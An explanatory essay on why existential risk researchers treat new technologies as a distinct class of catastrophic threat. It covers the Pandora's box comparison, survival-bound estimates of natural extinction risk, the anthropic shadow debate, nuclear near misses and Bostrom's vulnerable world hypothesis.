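# Why existential risk researchers treat new technologies as a separate class of catastrophic threat, and the "Pandora's box" comparison

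## What the claim is and where the "Pandora's box" comparison comes from

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Academic study of such risks took shape in the early 2000s, with its best-known centres at Oxford and Cambridge. The field also covers asteroids and volcanoes, but many of its researchers worry far more about technology. They hold that new and future technologies are a separate class of danger that ordinary ways of managing risk do not fit. Writers often sum up this view with the Greek myth of Pandora, who opened a container and let every human ill out into the world.

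### The terms

Most researchers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, graded dangers by scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly each person would suffer) and probability. A danger is "endurable" if people can recover or at least cope, and "terminal" if it kills its victims or cripples them permanently. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, call this perhaps the most canonical definition of the term. It includes a collapse that people survive but never recover from. Bostrom thought an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have qualified, but a smaller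 nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not, however terrible for the cities it hit.

The probability in this definition is subjective. Bostrom considers the first man-made existential risk to be the 1945 atomic bomb test, because some of the scientists involved had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test because people have to act on the knowledge they have, and what they knew then left some chance of disaster. This is a generous standard, since a technology can count as an existential risk simply because people don't yet know enough to rule out disaster, and can stop counting once they do.

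Global catastrophic risk is the wider term. It covers very large worldwide harm whether or not humanity could recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, was a global catastrophe that killed tens of millions of people, but it was nowhere near existential. Researchers also divide risks by origin. Natural risks, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, come from processes that do not depend on human action. Anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war and the release of an engineered virus, come from human activity.

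Researchers use "existential risk" in slightly different ways. The philosopher Huw Price, who helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reserved the phrase for catastrophic risks that are "our fault". In a newspaper essay, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) explained that scientists have studied asteroids and volcanoes comparatively well, that those dangers are arguably comparatively minor, and that most of the uncertainty is about technology. His usage puts technological risks in a separate class by definition. Under Bostrom's wider definition, a comet is an existential risk too, so anyone who thinks a new technology differs from a comet in kind has to argue for it.

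### The claim

Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge made that argument in *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom, who founded the institute at Oxford in 2005, was one of the brief's seven authors. The brief covers four technologies: synthetic biology (designing and building biological systems), geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), distributed manufacturing (which would let people make goods, including weapons, without central factories), and artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can think and plan across all the domains that humans can). It uses nuclear weapons as the earlier case. The first atomic bombs were about a thousand times as destructive as other weapons, and hydrogen bombs were a thousand times more destructive again. The bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Einstein's warning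 letter to President Roosevelt.

Five concerns are meant to set these technologies apart. The first is scale. Deaths could run to hundreds of millions or billions, and in some cases the survival of the species would be in doubt. The institute estimated the economic value of insuring against such a loss at $200 billion a year or more. The second is control. A nuclear weapon requires uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are rare and which governments can guard. An engineered pathogen might need only modest equipment and the right knowledge, so small states or terrorist groups could do what only great powers can do now. The third is speed. Technology may develop faster than politics can respond, and a government that reacts only when a technology is about to arrive may react too late.

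The remaining two concern experience. An insurer can estimate the likelihood of a house fire from past fires, but there is no comparable record of engineered pandemics, so any probability for them rests partly on speculation. People also cannot learn to handle such events by trial and error, a point Bostrom had made in 2002 about existential risks generally. People know how to live with car accidents, influenza, earthquakes and even reactor failures because these have happened many times, and habits and institutions grew out of the mistakes. No one would be left to learn from an existential disaster, so he argued that the usual approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and adjusting is unworkable.

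Only some of the five concerns distinguish technological risks from natural ones. A large enough asteroid would also kill on a massive scale and allow no second attempt. As Bostrom noted, however, smaller meteors strike the Earth, and their record helps scientists estimate the risk of a large impact; most of the serious existential risks have no such milder version. The case for treating technology separately therefore depends heavily on the lack of historical frequencies, together with the concerns about control and speed, which do not apply to asteroids.

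The Future of Humanity Institute concluded from the five concerns that it makes sense "to address the class of unprecedented risks as a whole", because experts can assess the risks of these diverse technologies in similar ways and the prudent responses are often similar. It proposed measures that work equally well for a virus and a computer program. Governments would put such risks on their national risk registers, pay scientists to report on the dangers of their own fields, and give researchers an anonymous channel for safety concerns.

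This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. One health ministry can handle diseases as different as measles and malaria, so a shared office does not show that the four technologies endanger people in the same way. The five concerns all apply to synthetic biology, but they fit the other technologies less well. By the institute's own account, geoengineering with sulphate particles was already within reach in 2014, so surprise at the speed of its development is hardly a concern, and the likely danger is a single country acting alone. Part of the worry about AGI is the opposite of proliferation, that one group or nation might gain a decisive advantage over all the rest. "Difficult to control" can therefore mean that too many people have a technology or that too few do. The label "unprecedented" also stops applying with time, as it has for nuclear weapons, which now have some eighty years of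 history.

### The myth

The oldest full version of Pandora's story is in *Works and Days*, a Greek poem Hesiod composed around 700 BC. Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans. In revenge, Zeus has the gods make a woman, Pandora, and sends her as a gift to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus. Although Prometheus had warned him to take nothing from Zeus, Epimetheus accepts her and realizes his mistake only afterwards. This fits his name, which means something like "afterthought", while Prometheus means "forethought". Pandora then lifts the lid from a great jar, and hardship and disease fly out. The diseases wander the earth in silence because Zeus has taken away their voices. Only *elpis*, usually translated as hope, remains under the rim when the lid closes.

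In Hesiod's version, Pandora's box is a *pithos*, a storage jar that could stand as tall as a person. The art historians Dora and Erwin Panofsky, in *Pandora's Box* (1956), traced the change to Erasmus of Rotterdam, who wrote *pyxis*, a small box, when he retold the story in Latin in the early sixteenth century. Hesiod also doesn't say that Pandora acted out of curiosity. Most modern retellings add that motive, which makes the story easy to apply to scientists.

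Readers since antiquity have puzzled over why hope is in the jar. The consoling answer is that Zeus left humans one good thing to offset the evils. But this doesn't explain why a good thing was stored with evils, or how hope could help people from inside the jar when the evils had to escape to affect them. Some readers therefore conclude that Zeus withheld hope. Others take *elpis* in its broader sense of expectation and count it among the evils; Nietzsche called hope the worst of them because it prolongs human torment. The fabulist Babrius avoided the difficulty by filling the jar with blessings instead. When someone opened it, the blessings flew back to the gods and only hope remained on earth.

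The Pandora myth was linked to technology before the modern comparison, because in Hesiod the jar is part of the punishment for Prometheus's theft of fire. Beard and Torres trace fears of science going wrong back at least to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), which is subtitled *The Modern Prometheus*.

### Joy's boxes and Price's moment

Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought Pandora into the modern debate about extinction with an article in *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned in particular about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. He had become uneasy in 1998, after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about humans merging with machines.

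The argument starts from self-replication. Joy wrote that a bomb goes off once, whereas a robot, an engineered organism or a molecular machine might copy itself and "quickly get out of control". In the extreme case, which nanotechnologists call the "gray goo problem", tiny replicators would out-compete living bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Because these technologies could copy themselves, a single laboratory accident could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

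Joy also argued that small groups or even individuals could use the new technologies to cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activities. The new technologies would require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials, so Joy called the threat "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought commerce made it worse. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century largely in their own laboratories, where secrecy was possible, but companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for the market, and nobody could cleanly separate the military uses from the civilian ones.

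Joy mentions Pandora only late in the article, where he writes that the "new Pandora's boxes" of the three fields "are almost open, yet we seem hardly to have noticed". He thought they could not be shut again because ideas, unlike uranium and plutonium, don't need mining and refining. They can be "freely copied", and once they are out they stay out. He also thought that defensive shields would be unachievable or as dangerous as the things they guarded against, so he concluded that people should give up certain lines of research, a proposal that drew sharp replies.

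In the article, Joy expected that a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost any product atom by atom, would quite probably come within twenty years. Twenty-six years later, nobody has built one. That counts against his timing and is a reason for caution about forecasts of technologies that are still mostly theoretical. But the distinction between dangers that rely on scarce matter and those that rely on copyable information does not depend on his forecast, and the 2014 brief drew nearly the same contrast when it compared synthetic biology with nuclear weapons.

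The comparison also doesn't fully fit Joy's argument. Someone opens a box at a particular moment, whereas Joy described "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" that adds up to great power and great danger. If so, there may be no moment when anyone could recognise the danger and decide not to go further. Joy partly answered this by adding that the last step, to uncontrolled self-replication, could come suddenly.

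In 2012 Huw Price proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price asked people to take seriously the possibility of "a 'Pandora's box' moment with AGI that, if missed, could be disastrous". Here he applied the image only to artificial general intelligence, whereas Joy had applied it to three fields at once. The new centre was also to study biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change.

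Price added at once that nobody was in a position to predict such a thing with certainty, "but that's the point!" His argument starts from this uncertainty and holds that somebody should find out more, because so much is at stake and so little is known. In an essay published the following January, he explained why he thought AGI in particular might be such a moment. Human intelligence, he argued, accounts for human control over the environment and has stayed roughly constant for many thousands of years. It is a product of biological accidents and constraints, such as the need for a head to pass through the birth canal. Machines free of those constraints might do what brains do much faster and much better, and intelligence would then no longer be constant. Such machines could be dangerous without being hostile. Price remarked at the launch that gorillas are dying out because humans manage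 the environment to suit themselves.

Price saw no compelling grounds for confidence that disaster would be avoided, and he thought this was itself a cause for concern, though he did not claim that disaster was likely. He had yet to see a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn, who had told him that in his darker moods he rated an accident with AI as a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Tallinn compared taking precautions to wearing a seat belt. This reasoning supports setting up a research centre, which costs little, but it would not by itself support Joy's demand that people abandon whole lines of inquiry. Because Price and Joy both used the Pandora's box image, it tends to hide how differently they used it.

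### A frame in the news

Joy and Price drew on an image that newspaper readers already knew. Communication researchers classify "Pandora's box" as a frame, a storyline about why an issue is a problem, who is responsible and what should happen. Frame analysis owes much to William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who in 1989 sorted decades of American media material on nuclear power (television news, newsmagazines, cartoons and opinion columns) into a handful of competing "packages". The package closest to Pandora's box was "runaway", in which people have released nuclear power and can no longer control it. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, this storyline and one about public accountability dominated the news after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, when *Time* magazine put the plant on its cover under the words "Nuclear Nightmare".

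The thesis *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* applied a version of the same method to what the anti-nuclear movement itself said over 34 years, using catalytic events to divide that time into periods. "Pandora's Box" does appear there, as the first of four successive packages. Two of the later packages are called "Mirage" and the other is called "Devil's Bargain".

John Durant, Martin Bauer and George Gaskell applied the approach to biotechnology in their 1998 sourcebook *Biotechnology in the Public Sphere*, for which researchers coded press articles from across Europe. The coding had separate frames for "Pandora's box" articles, which called for restraint in the face of an unknown risk, and "runaway" articles, which treated the technology as already adopted and beyond control, with harm still to come. Matthew Nisbet's widely used typology of science frames recombines the two and adds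 Frankenstein's monster. His description therefore covers both calls for precaution against possible catastrophe and the opposite message, fatalism about consequences that nobody can now avoid.

The European coding scheme shows that the comparison is ambiguous because its meaning depends on whether the box has been opened. The story is an argument for leaving a closed box alone, but it offers no course of action once the box is open, since nobody in the myth gathers the evils up again. A writer who uses the image therefore has to say or imply whether the box has been opened. Joy's "almost open" places the reader just before the opening, the latest point at which a warning still makes sense.

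It is harder to establish how often the press tells the story this way about AI. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) draws on 2,594 articles from eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Eleven coders found a usable storyline about AI in 1,588 of them. The most common frame was progress, with 35.5 percent of all the frames coded, followed by scientific and technical uncertainty with 16 percent and economic consequences with 13.1 percent. There is no separate figure for Pandora's box because Zai and colleagues combined it with the runaway and Frankenstein frames in a category called "boon and bane", which also includes euphoric accounts of AI as a cure for everything. Within that category, apocalyptic accounts were relatively common among campaign groups, citizens and experts from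 outside science, while politicians and business people tended to be euphoric.

The sample also ends on 17 November 2022, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it misses the period when extinction became a common theme in writing about AI. The later study *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading US dailies wrote cautiously about AI and focused more on everyday uses and present effects than on speculative futures. This does not suggest that doom came to dominate coverage, at least in the American quality press.

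Science news may nonetheless favour the Pandora's box comparison through its choice of research to cover. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, compared news coverage with 20.9 million journal articles published from 2012 to 2019. Mainstream outlets had reported on only 3.3 percent of them, and they favoured papers that combined earlier knowledge in unusual ways. Readers therefore hear disproportionately about the science with the least experience behind it, which most easily fits a story about unknown contents.

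### Three assertions in one picture

The "Pandora's box" comparison persuades partly by combining at least three separate claims: that nobody knows the contents beforehand, that nobody can reverse the release, and that the harm reaches everyone. One case shows that the first two can hold without the third. Around 2000, as Bostrom recounts, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal. They had not foreseen this result, and they soon published the work, so they could not take it back. But the virus does not affect humans, and the harm people feared would have required a further step, an analogous change to smallpox.

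Price's version of the comparison relies on ignorance of what the box contains. That ignorance can be partial. The builders of the atomic bomb had a fair idea of what it would do to a city, but much less of an idea how governments would behave once several of them owned it. An unopened container might also hold something good, such as a cure. Hesiod's jar holds only evils (apart, perhaps, from hope), so anyone who borrows it has already ruled out benefits. In its brief, by contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute expected very large benefits from the same technologies.

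Joy added the idea of irreversibility, which applies more to knowledge than to things. If a country sprayed sulphate into the stratosphere and disliked the result, it could stop, and the particles would settle out within a few years, though the damage done meanwhile might last and the technique would remain known. There is no comparable way to remove a published genetic sequence from circulation. Nuclear weapons fall somewhere in between, because any physicist can learn the principle but few can obtain the fuel.

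A risk that harms everyone is global, but it isn't necessarily existential. In Hesiod's poem, the ills Pandora releases afflict all of humankind, and people go on living with them. Beard and Torres observe that the old stories of worldwide catastrophe, from the Mesopotamian flood onward, always end with humanity surviving in some form, and that the idea of a total and irreversible end through natural causes is recent. In Bostrom's terms, the harm Pandora released was global and endurable. Anyone who uses her story to warn of extinction is claiming more than the myth contains and needs other evidence for that claim.

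## What a long record of survival shows, and why it does not cover new technologies

Researchers treat technological risks separately largely because these risks have no track record. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate its risk by counting past cases. But humans have lived with asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases throughout their existence, and the length of that time limits how dangerous these hazards can be.

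### The survival bound

Suppose extinction has the same probability, p, every year. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 1,000, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, but less than a 1 in 10^86 chance of lasting 200,000 years. Since humanity has survived that long, a risk that high is not believable. If p were 1 in 100,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 14 percent, and survival would be only mildly surprising.

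*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies this reasoning to fossils. Anatomically modern human remains from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, which the paper rounds to 200,000. It uses a continuous version of the formula, in which the chance of surviving t years at a constant yearly rate μ is e^(−μt). For small risks the two versions give practically the same answer. The paper then finds the rate at which the chance of surviving 200,000 years falls to a chosen cut-off. A cut-off of 10 percent gives a μ of ln(10)/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year, and a cut-off of one in a million gives about 1 in 14,000. If the true rate were higher than the second figure, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long.

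The bound covers all natural causes at once, including any that nobody has thought of, which is its main advantage over adding up separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and so on. The 10 percent is the chance that humanity would have survived if the yearly risk had been 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk really is that high. The second chance depends partly on what one believed before looking at the fossils. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) points out that someone who strongly favoured high rates at the start could accept the same evidence and still estimate a rate above the bound.

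A simpler version of the argument had appeared in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), in a report for the British government's chief scientific adviser. Beckstead and Ord argued that humans would have been unlikely to survive 2,000 centuries if the risk per century had been more than 1 in 500, since (1 − 1/500)^2,000 is less than 2 percent. For a longer record they used *Homo erectus*, which lasted about 1.8 million years, and put the limit at 1 in 5,000. They say (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 is also less than 2 percent, but it is about 2.7 percent. Correcting the limit to 1 in 4,600 hardly changes the argument. The choice of *Homo erectus* is more questionable, because that species lasted much longer than most human relatives did, which makes survival look easier than it was.

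### Checks against other species and past disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also used longer records. The genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and their closest extinct relatives, goes back about two million years. At the 10 percent cut-off, this gives an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 on the yearly risk of extinction. This is their lowest bound, but it is less reliable than the others. Several species of *Homo* died out in that time while the genus carried on, so the survival of the genus is weaker evidence about the prospects of any one species within it.

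Extinction rates in other species provide independent evidence. The highest fossil estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or roughly 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. Other methods give much lower rates. Hominins, the group that contains humans and their extinct relatives, seem to have gone extinct somewhat faster than mammals in general. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. All of these figures imply extinction rates below the bounds derived from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. Modern humans may also be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

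The frequency of natural disasters fits too, except perhaps for volcanic eruptions. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years. Palaeontologists count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, including the five largest, or about one every 30 million years. But by one recent estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen as often as every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe this as exceeding their loosest bound, but an annual chance of 1 in 17,000 is slightly below that bound of 1 in 14,000, though far above the tighter bound of 1 in 87,000. If every such eruption threatened to kill everyone, the tighter bound would be doubtful.

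The evidence suggests that most of them do not. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time. The much larger outpourings of lava that geologists connect with mass extinctions occur only once every 20 to 30 million years.

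### The anthropic shadow

Everyone who examines the fossil record belongs to a species that survived. If early humans needed a very long time to develop language, writing and science, any scientist looking back would find a long record of survival, however lucky that survival had been. This bias in the evidence is called an observation selection effect.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the bias leads scientists to underestimate natural risks. In its simplest model, a catastrophe happens in a given period with probability P, and humans survive it with probability Q. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that humans are still here, is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If an eruption like Toba has an even chance of occurring every million years (P = 0.5) and humans survive it one time in ten (Q = 0.1), the formula gives 0.05/0.55, or 1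 in 11. Survivors would therefore find traces of such eruptions in only one period out of eleven and estimate a frequency 5.5 times lower than the true one. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit. The paper concludes that for events certain to extinguish humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

If this were right, the survival bound would be worth little. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore tested it by adding a second random event to their model, the appearance of observers able to study their own past. When that event has a constant probability over time, the bias is small. Even if observers were expected to take billions of years to appear, the bound at the one-in-a-million cut-off rises only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the 10 percent bound rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because a species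 facing a very high extinction rate would have to produce observers early or not at all, so those observers would have a short history behind them, unlike humans.

The protection disappears if observers can never emerge before a fixed time of almost 200,000 years has passed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, since chance plays a part in nearly all biological and cultural change. They note that artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This evidence is indirect, because making art is far less advanced than carbon dating, but it makes a fixed timetable hard to defend.

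Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, a Martian who has studied Earth's history. A fatal eruption on Earth would have prevented Jack's existence but not Jill's. Yet both know how long life on Earth has lasted and how many eruptions it has survived. Since they have the same evidence about volcanoes, they should arrive at the same estimate of the risk. Jack could not have seen a fatal eruption in his past, but Thomas thinks his evidence supports that estimate just as strongly as Jill's does.

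Thomas argues that the 2010 calculation neglects a base rate. If the chance of an eruption in each period were one in two, survivors would expect to see eruptions in one of every eleven periods, but people who see that frequency should not therefore infer a chance of one in two. With Q at 0.1, a world with the higher chance would get through eleven periods about once in 700 attempts, whereas a world with a chance of 1 in 11 would do so about 39 percent of the time. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower figure. In Thomas's analysis, this cancels out the tendency of survivors to see fewer eruptions, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the actual chance.

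His objection to the 2019 paper is similar. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that observers evolved and ask what 200,000 years of survival adds to the evidence. But the evolution of observers is also evidence, because a high extinction rate would probably have ended the species before they appeared. When Thomas includes all the evidence, that the species has lasted 200,000 years and produced observers within that time, he gets the original e^(−μt) multiplied by a factor that does not depend on μ. The uncorrected bound therefore stands, even if observers need a fixed time to appear.

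The argument persuaded many readers who had taken the shadow for granted. Rose (2024) introduced it to the Effective Altruism Forum in a post that shared the paper's title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and commenters tested it on small examples. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After one year of survival, ordinary updating reduces the probability of the higher risk from 50 to about 36 percent. One commenter showed that the two standard rules for reasoning from one's own existence also give 36 percent if the world can last at most two years. Another found that one of the rules gives about 39 percent if there are two planets, which the first commenter attributed to a separate puzzle about how many observers there will ever be. They agreed that a substantial shadow would require a rule that nobody seems to have defended.

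Some researchers accept the anthropic shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates that it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases, which still leaves millions of years. The paper also argues that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an over-inflated balloon. If so, natural and technological risks would be hard to separate. But this argument depends on the shadow being real, and Thomas's criticism of that assumption looks correct for the models he examines.

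### Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons

The survival bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. Some natural hazards may have grown, and the risk researcher Seth Baum has objected that natural hazards can harm modern societies in new ways. The bound is still useful in such cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that an estimate of more than 1 in 1,000 a year for the extinction risk from natural disease implies that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the ancient risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on their tightest bound. Most of the risk would then come from human activity.

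In one unusual case, the natural record does seem to cover a new technology, the particle accelerator. Some physicists have worried that an accelerator might trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the Earth and much else. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for some 4.5 billion years without triggering one. Ćirković and colleagues rejected this reassurance because nobody would have been alive to observe a collapse. Tegmark and Bostrom had already looked for a way around this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). If such catastrophes were frequent, observers should find themselves on a planet that formed early, but the Earth formed late. From this they calculated, with 95 percent confidence, that the average time between catastrophes is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas holds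 that the direct argument from survival was sound all along and gives a figure of 4.5 billion years.

The long record of survival covers particle accelerators because similar collisions occur in nature, but nuclear war has no natural equivalent. Engineered pathogens also fall outside the record because, as Beckstead and Ord explain, engineering could overcome the limits that natural selection places on how deadly and contagious a germ becomes.

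The record for nuclear weapons begins in 1945, so it covers 81 years by 2026. At the 10 percent cut-off, that record rules out only yearly risks above about 1 in 36, since (1 − 1/36)^81 is roughly 0.1. At the one-in-a-million cut-off, it rules out only yearly risks above about 1 in 6. For a technology that has existed for a single year, the 10 percent cut-off rules out only yearly risks above 90 percent. The table lists these figures alongside those for natural risks.

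| Record | Years | Highest yearly risk left at the 10% cut-off | Highest yearly risk left at the one-in-a-million cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 6 |
| A technology one year old | 1 | 9 in 10 | 999,999 in 1,000,000 |

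Surviving alongside a new technology provides evidence of its safety only slowly. If nuclear weapons carried an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity would have had a 92 percent chance of surviving the first 81 years, so having survived them is almost no evidence against such a risk. Yet that risk would add up to nearly 10 percent over a century. Ruling it out at the 10 percent cut-off would take about 2,300 years, the time needed for the chance of survival to fall to 10 percent.

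None of this is evidence that the risk is high. The formula gives the same 90 percent for a new brand of toothpaste with a one-year record, because the bound depends only on elapsed time and not on whether an invention is harmless or lethal. Judging whether a new technology is dangerous or safe requires other evidence, such as how it works or what happened with earlier inventions.

### Near misses

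The survival formula also gives the same result for a quiet year and a year of narrow escapes, because its only input is whether the catastrophe occurred. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the occasions when nuclear war came close. The most famous is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy later said the odds of war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". Beckstead and Ord thought this made it doubtful that humanity could go 500 or 5,000 centuries without causing a catastrophe.

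Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use Kennedy's remark to argue that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones. If the chance of war in 1962 was one in three, and one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction through nuclear winter (a collapse of harvests after soot blocks sunlight), the risk of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk and over 250 times their tightest.

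The calculation is weak because it relies on Kennedy's impression, though he was unusually well placed to have one, and on a guess of one in a thousand for nuclear winter. It also compares the worst year of the nuclear age with a long-run average. If 1962 had been the only dangerous year since 1945, the average risk would be about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is lower than the bound of 1 in 87,000 but still higher than 1 in 870,000. Raising the nuclear winter figure tenfold would put the average above both. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of human-made risk rely far more on speculation. Their conclusion may well be right, but this example alone is not enough to support it.

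False alarms are a second kind of near miss. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) describes one that occurred on the night of 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker where the Soviet military monitored its early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile on its way from the United States, and then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false and reported it as such. According to *The Man Who Saved the World*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, he acted on a gut feeling, and the satellite system had malfunctioned.

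In January 1995 Russian radar operators picked up a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast, with a flight path like that of a missile launched from a submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and aides activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

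Researchers draw opposite lessons from such episodes. Chatham House, the policy institute, concluded from declassified documents, testimonies and interviews that the world "has, indeed, been lucky", because individuals had several times prevented disaster by their own decisions, often disobeying protocol. On this reading, the safeguards failed and those individuals happened to make up for it. Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had behaved prudently and none of the cases came very close to war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

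Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened next. The claim that Petrov saved the world depends on Soviet leaders having been ready to launch as soon as their sensors reported an attack. Pavel Podvig, who runs the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), considers this wrong. He writes that the United States was ready to do this, but the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. On his account, a mistaken report from Petrov would have been checked further before anyone fired. Bruce Blair, a specialist in Cold War nuclear strategy, thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Neither view can be tested, so the same event can count as a failure of the warning system or as a success of the larger system around it.

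The arithmetic of survival can also be applied to near misses. If all 12 of Tertrais's technical incidents had carried the same independent chance of leading to war, the 10 percent cut-off would exclude only chances above about 17 percent per incident. For the 37 crises, the figure is about 6 percent. These limits are loose, and Cuba was surely more dangerous than most of the others. A long list of close calls is ambiguous evidence because each additional case shows both that things went wrong more often than people had thought and that one more failure did not lead to war.

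The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that secrecy leaves the list of known cases biased and incomplete. He suggests that a better list could help set a lower limit on nuclear risk, since the true number of cases is presumably higher. However, a count of incidents sets a lower limit only on how often incidents happen. Estimating the probability of war also requires estimating how likely each incident was to escalate, which is where Chatham House and Tertrais disagree.

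Near misses are useful however the dispute is settled. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their direct communications link after the Cuban missile crisis. Bostrom's claim that people cannot learn about existential risks by trial and error therefore needs some qualification, because they can learn from errors that stop short of disaster. But they can do this only if the technology is already in use and fails in smaller ways first.

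## Invention as drawing from an urn: the vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if people invented something that gave them no chance to learn from smaller failures. He compared research to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one so far. Bostrom attributed this to luck, since nobody was being especially careful.

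With both the urn and Pandora's box, nobody knows the contents beforehand and nobody can put back what comes out. But Pandora opens her box only once, while researchers keep drawing from the urn, so black balls matter even if they are rare. If one ball in 1,000 were black, the chance of having drawn one would reach about 50 percent after 700 draws.

### Easy nukes

In his main example, Bostrom changes one fact of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

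Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could persuade other physicists not to publish only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would work out why. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Confiscating the materials would be hopeless because glass and metal are everywhere. Sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and people who "want to 'see what would happen'" would start destroying cities. In the optimistic version of the story, the survivors abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

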